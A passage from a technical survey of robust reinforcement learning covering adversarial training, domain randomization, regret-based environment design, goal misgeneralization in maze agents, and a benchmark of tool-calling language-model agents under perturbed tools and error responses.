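where $a^1_t$ is the robot's action and $a^2_t$ the adversary's force. The two networks train in alternating blocks. As in the method of Cha and colleagues, the extra forces stand in for errors in the simulator's dynamics. Their forces were random, whereas RARL's adversary learns which ones do the most damage. The engineer still has to limit their size. In their version for the hopper, Chen and colleagues allow 5 newtons on the foot.

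*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, a 2026 extension, notes that with finitely many states and actions the game has at least one equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Training may not find one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the search as potentially prohibitive with deep networks because the objective lacks the simple shape that guarantees convergence.

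Training a robot against an adversary can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a very simple game. Let x be how far the robot leans forward and y the force pushing it backward, and suppose the return is xy, so leaning into the push helps. The robot adjusts x to raise the return, and the adversary adjusts y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step, so they move away from the equilibrium. If they take turns with small steps, they circle it without reaching it. In a larger game, the robot may likewise learn to resist one kind of push and lose that skill when the adversary switches to another.

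The adversary can also become too strong too early. According to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the adversary's best choice is almost always the largest disturbance allowed. The paper therefore adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, which favours weaker disturbances until the driver can cope with stronger ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, instead make the robot's updates account for how the adversary will respond. They also drop the requirement that the players' rewards be exact opposites, and report more stable training on robot control and highway merging.

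Chen and colleagues' settings suggest that RARL can need a lot of tuning. On the hopper, the policy and the adversary trained in equal turns from the start. In one version for a car-racing game, the driver received five blocks of updates for each block the adversary received. The adversary also had a warm-up of 300,000 steps and applied no force with probability 0.5.

### When failures leave nothing to learn from

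Reinforcement learning improves a policy by making its more successful actions more likely, so it has nothing to reinforce if every episode fails completely. Rajeswaran and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when they trained on the worst episodes from the beginning. Training was unstable because it penalised failure before the policy had found good behaviour. They instead trained on all the episodes for the first rounds, then switched to the worst fraction.

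Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied a more severe case in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Their attack changes only the starting state, making up to three small additions, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter. In some kitchens these changes reduced the score almost to zero, although the task could still be completed. Training directly on such kitchens may fail because the policy earns no reward there.

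The method, Boosted Adversarial Training, first uses supervised learning to restore some basic competence. It records 20 games in the normal kitchen, adds the extra objects to the recorded states, and trains the policy to act in the edited states much as it did in the originals. It slightly blurs the target probabilities so that the policy does not simply learn to ignore the objects. A second loss term keeps the policy's behaviour in the normal kitchen close to the original.

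Reinforcement learning then continues on a mixture of normal, randomly altered and adversarial kitchens. This stage maximises the average return over the mixture, even though Wang and Liu state their goal as a worst-case problem. The attack algorithm generates the adversarial kitchens beforehand, so the policy doesn't have to adapt to a second learner that changes during training.

The table gives average scores in three of the six kitchens, first without changes and then under attack:

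| Kitchen | Extra ordinary training | Varied starting states | Boosted Adversarial Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 399.5 → 5.0 | 391.7 → 90.8 | 459.7 → 196.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 → 36.8 | 311.7 → 221.1 | 372.8 → 197.2 |
| Matrix | 320.6 → 10.8 | 330.9 → 106.1 | 335.9 → 107.6 |

Extra training alone gave almost no protection. Boosted Adversarial Training did best in all three unaltered kitchens, but under attack its results ranged from much better to worse than those of training with varied starting states. The supervised stage also relies on the old actions remaining roughly correct. That is reasonable when someone leaves an onion on a counter, but less so when a robot's torso doubles in weight and the old torques no longer keep it upright.

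Pessimism can also hinder a planner that does not train a policy. Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, simulated a small ball pushing a T-shaped block into position. At each step, the planner draws 128 candidate action sequences, each half a second long, and simulates them all in up to 64 versions of the physics. The cost of a sequence can be its average, highest or lowest across the versions. The planner carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost, then plans again.

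Over 20 trials, the optimistic planner, which used the lowest cost, did best or nearly best. The pessimistic planner generally did worst, often stalled, and deteriorated as the number of versions of the physics grew. Esteban and colleagues explain the result with an example of two candidate plans. The first has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three versions of the physics, and the second costs 4 in all three. Planners that use the highest or average cost choose the second. The optimistic planner chooses the first, which may be the only one that moves the block usefully. Most random actions miss the block, so even an unreliable way of making contact is valuable, and frequent replanning lets the planner recover if the attempt fails.

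Esteban and colleagues call the work extremely preliminary. It covers one simulated task in which a failed push does little harm, whereas a walking robot that takes a risk on its next step may fall before it can plan again. Worst-case planning can also serve a different purpose when a frozen policy already supplies competent actions, because the planner does not have to find them.

### Average and robust control in linear systems

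For neural networks, there is little theory to show which objective needs less data. Linear systems allow a more exact comparison. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and control input, plus random noise:

$$X_{t+1}=AX_t+BU_t+W_t.$$

The controller sets $U_t=KX_t$ and tries to keep a long-run average of squared state and squared control effort low. The engineer does not know A and B, but estimates them from N experiments with random inputs. The data also give a confidence region that very probably contains the true values. The engineer can then design K in three ways:

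- **Certainty equivalence** treats the estimate as exact.
- **Domain randomization** minimises the average cost over the confidence region.
- **Robust control** minimises the largest regret over the region. Fujinami and colleagues note that this is unusual, since robust control normally minimises the largest cost, but it simplifies the analysis.

The table gives the main term in each bound on excess cost, the amount by which a controller's cost exceeds the optimum. It also gives the factors that differ between the burn-in times, which are the numbers of experiments after which the bounds are guaranteed to hold. Both columns omit constants.

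| Method | Excess cost | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ |
| Domain randomization | $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{11}\max(\lVert B\rVert,1)^{16}$ |
| Robust control | $d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert/N$ | the larger of $\lVert P\rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$ |

Here H measures how much an error in each parameter raises the cost, F measures how much an experiment reveals about each parameter, and d is the number of parameters. P grows as the system becomes harder to control. The radius r describes how far the parameters can vary from their true values while a controller designed for one version of the system still stabilises the others.

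The errors of certainty equivalence, domain randomization and robust control all shrink in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of experiments, so ten times as many experiments cut them to about a tenth. Earlier analysis had guaranteed only $1/\sqrt N$ for robust control. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization achieve the best possible main error term, up to a constant factor. That term adds up the errors over all parameters, whereas the bound for robust control is computed as if every parameter were as damaging as the worst one. With 18 independent parameters of which only one affects the cost, the robust bound is 18 times as large.

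The result for domain randomization depends on narrowing the distribution as data accumulate. The bound contains a term proportional to the distribution's width, so if the width stayed fixed, a gap would remain however many more experiments were run. This supports measuring the robot before choosing the randomization ranges.

Robust control does better than certainty equivalence when data are scarce. Suppose a state grows by 5% per step without control (A = 1.05), but A is estimated as 1.01. Certainty equivalence gives K = −0.0424, which leaves the true system growing by 0.76% per step, so its long-run cost is infinite. Robust control finds a stabilising controller if its confidence region contains the true value and stays between 0.3 and 1.8. For this system, r is at least 0.75, so $1/r^2$ is below 2. A general-purpose bound gives r = 2 × 10⁻¹³, which shows how loose such guarantees can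 be.

Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the burn-in of domain randomization lies between those of robust control and certainty equivalence, although their proved bound for it is the largest of the three. They also conjecture that a better proof would not remove robust control's larger main term. Their experiments are consistent with both conjectures. In 500 runs on a system with three state variables, domain randomization and robust control stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and domain randomization later converged faster than robust control.

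These results may make the average look safer than it is in reinforcement learning. An unstable linear system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails on any set of systems with positive probability has an infinite average, and minimising the average rules out such failures. But a fallen hopper loses only a finite return, so a policy can fall often and still have a good average. The theory also assumes that the true system is linear and very probably lies inside the confidence region, so it does not cover friction or motor effects that the simulator omits.

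Domain randomization is also easier to compute than robust control, which requires computationally demanding optimisation even for linear systems. Fujinami and colleagues optimise average performance by gradient descent on sampled systems. Their algorithm skips any system that the current controller fails to stabilise, and they have no proof that it converges. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, start from a controller that stabilises every sampled system and limit each update so that the controller still stabilises them all. They prove that the average cost falls steadily, but need a further assumption about the shape of the cost to prove that the method reaches the best controller.

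### Comparing robust methods on common tests

Most papers test a robust method on the changes it was designed for. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues published a broader comparison in RobustRLlib, which contains 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms and covers 273 perturbation configurations. The main experiment ran 14 of the robust algorithms and all 6 standard ones on 220 configurations, at four levels of severity. For the hopper, these levels changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

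Robust methods outscored standard methods by 10.3 points at the mildest level of change and 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 0 typically represents a random policy and 100 a strong one. Scores fell for both groups as the changes grew. Some of this decline may come from narrow training. In the locomotion tasks, the domain-randomized SAC policy trained on variations of only 10%, so the three more severe levels were outside its training ranges.

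Part of the overall lead comes from stronger underlying algorithms. The table separates the two effects for four groups of methods:

| Group | Lead over the same algorithm without the robust component | Lead over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online training in perturbed environments, such as domain randomization and RARL | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Online training with a changed objective or altered observations | +5.5 | +9.5 |
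| Training from fixed data with generated future states | +2.5 | +9.8 |
| Training from fixed data that the method alters or extends | −0.1 | +7.6 |

Methods that train from fixed data gained little from their robust components, and the uncertainty intervals for both groups of these methods include zero. Each figure in the middle column is based on one to three algorithms, so little can be inferred from it about individual methods.

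Methods sometimes did best on disturbances they were not designed to handle. In separate tests on the hopper, domain randomization with SAC led on changed dynamics, its intended target, but also on execution delays, which its training had not varied. (Chen and colleagues call this method DR-SAC, but it is different from Cui and colleagues' distributionally robust algorithm of the same name.) ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts observations, led on both observation and action errors. However, it also has a memory of 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for its standard counterpart, so its lead cannot be attributed to the adversary alone.

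Combined changes were much harder. In one test, the hopper had altered friction, masses and motor strength, noisy torques, delayed actions and occasional pushes of 119 newtons. ATLA-SA and the strongest method trained from fixed data both scored less than half of what they normally did.

A policy can also earn a high return despite a problem that its objective doesn't measure. In a simulated drawer-opening task, domain-randomized training matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that also penalises unsafe behaviour. But SPiDR kept the strain on the robot's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, while the domain-randomized policy did so in none.

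## Letting the training process choose its environments

Domain randomization usually draws environments from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the policy has learned. The policy therefore learns little from many episodes, because it already succeeds every time or cannot succeed at all. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) generated mazes with a piece of cheese in the top-left corner and a 25% chance of a wall on each remaining square. In about 18% of these mazes, no path led to the cheese.

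Random sampling also rarely produces environments that require a particular skill. If a layout needs walls on ten particular squares, this generator places all ten about once in a million mazes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the policy can walk around the door and ignore the key, so it gets little practice at using keys. The methods below measure how the policy performs in different environments and use the results to choose what it trains on next.

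### Widening the ranges as the policy improves

Automatic domain randomization adjusts the range of each environment parameter during training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced it to train a robot hand in simulation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start each parameter at a single value measured on the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
2. Pick a parameter at random, fix it at one end of its range, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
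3. Run the policy in this environment and record how many successes it achieves.
4. After enough results for that end of the range, take their average. If it reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, move the end inwards. Then clear the results and repeat.

Suppose the range for friction is 0.9 to 1.1 and the step is 0.05. If the policy does well at 1.1, the range grows to 0.9–1.15, and if it does badly, the range shrinks to 0.9–1.05. Between these tests, the policy trains in environments with every parameter drawn from its current range.

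The OpenAI team compared the hand's policies on a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The team tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and 10 on the physical hand. The widths in the table are geometric means over all parameters, calculated from the average logarithms that the team reported and given relative to the first automatic policy.

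| How the ranges were set | Relative width | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 13.8 days of training | at most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, 0.6 days | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, 4.4 days | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, 13.8 days | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longer and with more computing power | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
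| Automatically, the widest ranges | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, because they differed only in their training environments. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the test used those same ranges, but far worse on the real hand. The other rows do not separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training, because the ranges grew as training went on.

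A further experiment tested whether widening the ranges gradually mattered. The team trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, which were those the automatic method had reached at four stages. All of them learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew during training, and learning was slowest on the widest fixed ranges. This may help explain why Hamed and colleagues found little benefit from very broad fixed ranges.

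Training for the Rubik's Cube ran for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. According to OpenAI, the real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% when it took the maximum of 26.

Each of the method's tests fixes only one parameter and averages over the others, so a rare combination of values that always causes failure barely affects the ranges. The method also adjusts only numbers within separate ranges, so it cannot arrange walls into a maze.

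### A teacher that earns regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general approach. The engineer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a teacher algorithm chooses levels for a student policy to train on. A level is one fully specified version of the environment, such as a maze with every wall's position set.

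The result depends on the teacher's objective. A teacher that chooses environments uniformly at random is equivalent to domain randomization. One that minimises the student's return can make the task impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in their maze, about 80% of the levels the teacher kept in most runs were unsolvable, and the student failed even in ordinary mazes.

Dennis and colleagues instead reward the teacher for the student's regret, which is zero on an impossible level. Their algorithm, PAIRED, uses a second student, the antagonist, to estimate the best achievable return. The student the engineer wants to train is called the protagonist.

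In each round, the teacher builds a maze by placing the student, the goal and then the walls, one object at a time. Both students play the maze several times. If $G^A_i$ and $G^P_i$ are the returns of the antagonist and the protagonist in their i-th of n attempts, the estimated regret is

$$\hat R=\max_i G^A_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G^P_i.$$

The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

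If faster solutions receive more reward, the teacher's reward is highest for the easiest mazes that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the protagonist fails in two mazes that the antagonist solves in 10 and 50 steps, the estimated regrets are 0.90 and 0.61, so the teacher gets more reward for the easier maze. Once the protagonist can solve it, the teacher has to find a harder one. Difficulty can therefore rise without an engineer planning the sequence.

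Dennis and colleagues tested the students on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's student succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for worst-case training and none for domain randomization. In another, called Maze, it succeeded in 18% of trials, and the other two methods never succeeded.

In another experiment, the teacher could apply torques to a simulated hopper's joints. The limit on these torques rose from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own strength over the first 300 rounds and was then removed. The worst-case teacher drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible, and the hopper it trained coped better with changes in mass and friction.

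### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy in PAIRED minimises the largest regret over all levels if training reaches an equilibrium in which the teacher and the antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist.

Under further conditions, that policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose successes earn between 0.8 and 1, failures earn between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret is never more than 0.2. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so minimising the largest regret rules it out. In general, the argument requires returns to vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure.

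Discounting can violate this condition. At γ = 0.99, a success with a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 if it takes 10 steps and 0.37 if it takes 100. These two successes differ by more than 0.5, but the slower one is worth only 0.37 more than a failure, so the theorem doesn't apply.

In practice, training may not reach the equilibrium. Even the two-player game with the leaning robot did not converge, and PAIRED has three learners. If the antagonist and protagonist both fail on a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero, so the teacher gets no reward for choosing that level, even though the protagonist needs to train on it.

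The teacher is also hard to train, because it places dozens of objects before it receives a single reward and tends to settle on levels that are too similar. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) adds bonuses for varied choices, has the students imitate each other, and reports results comparable to methods that replay stored levels. But Mead and colleagues find that replay methods still tend to do better.

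### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) chooses levels without a trained teacher. It generates levels at random, runs the current policy on them, and gives each a score meant to estimate regret. It keeps the highest-scoring levels in a buffer of limited size and draws from that buffer for more training. In the robust version, the policy trains only on levels from the buffer, and new random levels serve only as candidates for it.

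The scores go out of date as the policy learns, so the method must sometimes revisit levels that it has neglected. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying level i as

$$P_i=(1-\tau)\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}+\tau\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{rank}_i$ is 1 for the highest-scoring level, c is the current count of replays, and $C_i$ is the count when level i was last used. The first term favours levels with high scores, the second favours levels that haven't been used recently, and τ sets the balance between them. The first term gives the top level twice the weight of the second-ranked level when β = 1, and four times the weight when β = 0.5.

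PLR can only keep levels that the random generator has produced. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as adding a wall or moving the starting position. It scores the edited levels and keeps those that rank highly. A maze can therefore become more complicated over many edits, even if random generation would almost never produce the final version.

### Estimating regret

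Without an antagonist, PLR and ACCEL need another way to estimate regret. Two common scores use the value function V, which the training algorithm learns alongside the policy. For an episode of T steps, they are

$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\,0\Big),\qquad \mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

In positive value loss (PVL), $\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$ measures how much better a step went than V predicted, and λ sets the weight of later steps. PVL is therefore high when an episode goes better than expected. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares V with $R_{\max}$, the policy's best return so far on the level. If the policy has never found a good solution, both $R_{\max}$ and the score are too low.

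*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor, using 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the policy could still learn from a level, and correlated only slightly with the policy's success rate on it. PVL did a little better but was so noisy that it still prioritized levels the policy had already mastered. Choosing levels by regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute the true regret, which suggests that the problem was how poorly these scores estimate it.

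They score how much the policy can still learn from a level by its learnability, p(1−p), where p is the policy's success rate on that level. The factor p is the chance that an episode produces a success to reinforce, and 1−p is the room left for improvement. The last column of the table gives the true regret for comparison, assuming that a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the best policy always succeeds.

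| Success rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Regret 1−p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Learnability is the same for a level with a 10% success rate as for one with 90%, although regret is nine times higher on the first. It is zero for a solvable level on which the policy always fails, where regret is highest. A method that selects levels by learnability therefore loses the minimax-regret guarantee, but it picks levels that are useful to train on now.

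Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, runs the policy on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from these levels and the other half from random ones. The algorithm outperformed domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in four sets of tasks, including on the levels where each policy did worst. But measuring the success rate p takes many episodes. A level with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of producing no successes in ten attempts, and would then score zero.

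### Better estimates and levels written as code

More recent work has tried to improve the estimates of regret. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to PVL that measures how badly a learned model predicts the next state. It also favours levels when training on them is followed by lower estimated regret on other levels. After the same number of updates in a set of mazes, its method solved 22% more test mazes than ACCEL, in relative terms, and used 6% more computing time.

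Mead and colleagues point out that PVL rewards levels that go better than expected, while a difficult level is more likely to go worse. Their score measures opportunities that the policy missed. Suppose V predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. The policy then reaches a junction where V predicts 0.8, but takes a wrong turn and fails. If V is accurate and the maze is deterministic, a better policy could have repeated the steps to the junction and earned about 0.8 from there, ignoring discounting. The regret is therefore at least 0.5. The full score averages similar gaps over the whole episode.

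If V is too high on an impossible level, the policy could seem to be missing reward there, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the policy has never solved. Like learnability, their score therefore ignores solvable levels on which the policy always fails.

They also train a teacher that builds each maze while the student explores it, generating only the parts that come into view, so the teacher receives rewards throughout the episode instead of one at the end. In mazes with a key and a locked door, Sampling for Learnability and PLR with either of the older scores did poorly. PLR with the new score did much better, and the new teacher did best, with a larger lead in bigger mazes, but training with it took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

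All of these methods search a space of levels that an engineer defined in advance. Mitsides and colleagues instead have a language model write new levels as Python programs. They tested the method on Craftax, a survival game with dungeons and combat. Each program sets the starting world, a goal and some of the rules, such as how much damage an attack does.

The language model starts from an earlier level that the policy solves at least half the time, and receives a report on the policy's current abilities. It describes a new level in words, then writes its code. A short trial run removes programs that crash. The policy spends 20% of its training in the full game and the rest in generated levels, replaying earlier ones according to their learnability.

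Generated levels also need a large bonus for reaching their goals. Without it, the policy collected easy rewards, such as those for eating, and didn't practice the skill the level was designed to teach. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the policy wasn't attempting. With the bonus, the method's average return was 17% higher than that of the best competing method, and its policy sometimes won late-game fights that the other methods' policies never won.

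### When the policy learns the wrong goal

The choice of levels can also affect which goal the policy pursues. In a new environment, a policy can lose a skill, as when a hopper falls over, or it can keep its skills but use them for the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". The two goals lead to different behaviour only in "revealing" levels, where the cheese is somewhere else. In these levels, a mouse that has learned the wrong goal runs straight to the empty corner.

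Their first theorem shows that training for the average return allows this to happen. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training, and suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1. Because training is rarely perfect, they assume only that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The proof uses a policy that always goes to the corner. This policy loses no return on ordinary levels and at most 1 on a revealing level, so its average loss is at most α.

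The same policy can do very badly in deployment. Let β be the share of deployment levels that are revealing, and suppose that pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than C on each of those levels. The policy then falls more than βC short of the best return. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.9, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy.

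The second theorem shows that training to minimize the largest regret prevents this. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any mixture of the levels. Since the policy can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable value is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, one revealing level is enough to make its largest regret high, however rare such levels are.

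The theorem assumes that the teacher can include levels in training that reveal a wrong goal, and that the reward is correct on those levels. The engineer does not need to know which wrong goal to expect. The theorem also assumes that the teacher finds the level with the highest regret, but the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the teacher's error.

The policy must also be able to observe everything that distinguishes one level from another, but a robot often cannot. In the earlier load-carrying example, policy C minimised the largest regret, but if the robot cannot tell which load it has and every load in deployment is light, C earns 15 less than policy A. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that allows for hidden information by adding a term for this kind of loss.

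### How rare is too rare

They tested the theory in three environments, varying the share of revealing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%. The last column of the table shows roughly how common these levels had to be before agents trained with domain randomization learned the intended goal.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
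| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, only opening chests earns a reward, but each chest requires a key. A policy trained where keys are scarce may learn to value them for their own sake, and keep collecting them when few chests are left to open. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encouraged the wrong goal by including the dish's position six times in the policy's input. The results show that a policy can learn the wrong goal, but not how often this would happen by accident.

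Below these shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels. On revealing levels they scored highly on the wrong goal, so their low return there was not simply due to a loss of skill.

Robust PLR and ACCEL usually chose revealing levels more often than chance. In Cheese in the Corner, both taught the intended goal when these levels made up 1% of the training distribution, while domain randomization needed 10%. Each run took about twice as long because the methods also scored new levels. Training domain randomization for longer did not close the gap in Cheese on a Dish, where it was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

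The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. Robust PLR can replay a revealing level only after finding one. With the study's settings, it would generate about 3 million levels in a run, and if 0.001% of levels were revealing, that would include only about 30. ACCEL can produce more revealing levels by editing copies of one, but the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even with no revealing levels in the original distribution.

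Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated the best achievable return from the highest return seen so far. With few chests in a revealing level, the policy rarely achieved a high return by chance, so ACCEL underestimated the level's regret. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL performed well in all three environments, even at the lowest share of revealing levels. That calculation compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most environments where engineers would want to use the method.

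## Perturbed training environments for language-model agents

An engineer can change a simulated robot's mass or move a wall in a maze. When a language model calls software tools, its environment is mostly text, but the reinforcement learning setup has the same parts as in those simulations. The policy is the language model, which reads the conversation so far and writes a tool call consisting of a tool's name and the values to pass to it.

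In Zhou and colleagues' scheme for AgentRobustBench, the state covers what the user really wants, how each tool works internally, and whether each service is running. The agent observes only the user's request, the names and descriptions of the tools, and the results of its earlier calls. The tool list determines which actions it can take. The dynamics determine what happens when a call runs, including any timeouts and server errors.

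### Testing 21 models with faulty tools

AgentRobustBench applies 22 types of perturbation to 199 single-turn tasks from five earlier test sets, producing 3,522 altered tasks. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged from the individual results of the 21 models. The category names are those of Zhou and colleagues.

| Category | Types | What changes | Mean drop | Range across models |
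|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typos in the request, or new wording for the request or the tools' documentation | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name, or several similar tools | 15.0 | −1.0 to 20.0 |
| Reward | 6 | A near-copy of the right tool, with misleading names or claims about cost and speed | 40.8 | 31.8 to 50.9 |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error | 29.3 | 17.4 to 57.7 |

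The small figure for observations hides a larger effect of typos, which cost 7.7 points on average. Rewording the tools' documentation cost almost nothing.

In the reward category, a rival tool's name may end in "_Budget" even though its description lists a higher cost. Models often relied on the name. One 3-billion-parameter model picked the right tool 20% of the time against such a rival, and 39% when the rival's name ended in a neutral "_1".

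The 40.8-point average may overstate the damage that misleading descriptions do in practice. Two of the six types abbreviate the right tool's name, and these were by far the hardest. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 10 to 16 points on three of the other types but 33 on the category as a whole. Both abbreviated types are among the four for which Zhou and colleagues found no exactly matching bug report. In one of their examples, the list contains `mutation_type.find` and `mut_type.find`, the request mentions neither cost nor speed, and the scorer accepts only the abbreviated name. Choosing the full name there is arguably not a mistake. The drops may also partly reflect a different mix of tasks, because most action types and all reward types apply to only some of the 199 tasks, while the clean score covers all of them.

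For the transition category, the test program intercepts the agent's first call and returns a fixed error message. The agent then has one more turn, and gets full credit for making the correct call and none for giving up. This rule makes sense for a timeout, but one of the six messages reports invalid or expired credentials, and repeating a call with the same credentials would normally fail again. The test therefore rewards persistence even where a careful agent might stop and tell the user.

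Larger models did not reliably lose less. The table compares the smallest and largest members of three model families:

| Family | Size (billions of parameters) | Reward drop | Transition drop | Accuracy on all altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 → 32 | 40.9 → 36.6 | 29.3 → 37.7 | 44.8% → 52.4% |
| LoopTool | 8 → 32 | 42.9 → 50.9 | 29.6 → 39.6 | 47.6% → 50.8% |
| MUA-RL | 8 → 32 | 40.1 → 39.7 | 22.9 → 21.8 | 47.9% → 52.7% |

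Each drop is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The last column rises with model size in all three families, because the larger models started from a higher clean score or lost less elsewhere. Comparing drops also makes weak models look more robust than they are, because they have fewer points to lose. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest transition drop, but it solved only 52% of the unaltered tasks.

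None of the 21 models is close to today's best. The open models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and o4-mini, the only closed one, dates from 2025. The results show where small agents fail, but leading agents may fail in other places or less often.

### Replacing clean tasks with perturbed ones

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization to one of these small models. They started from ToolRL, a public recipe that trains the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 clean examples. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score depends on whether an answer names the correct tool and passes it the correct values.

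The code and settings stayed the same, and only the training data changed. One version used only perturbed examples, drawn evenly from the 16 types of observation, action and reward perturbation. Another left about half of the examples unperturbed. Neither included transition errors, because those appear only when a tool runs, and the recipe trains on fixed examples without running tools.

| | Clean data | Half perturbed | All perturbed |
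|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| Observation drop | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
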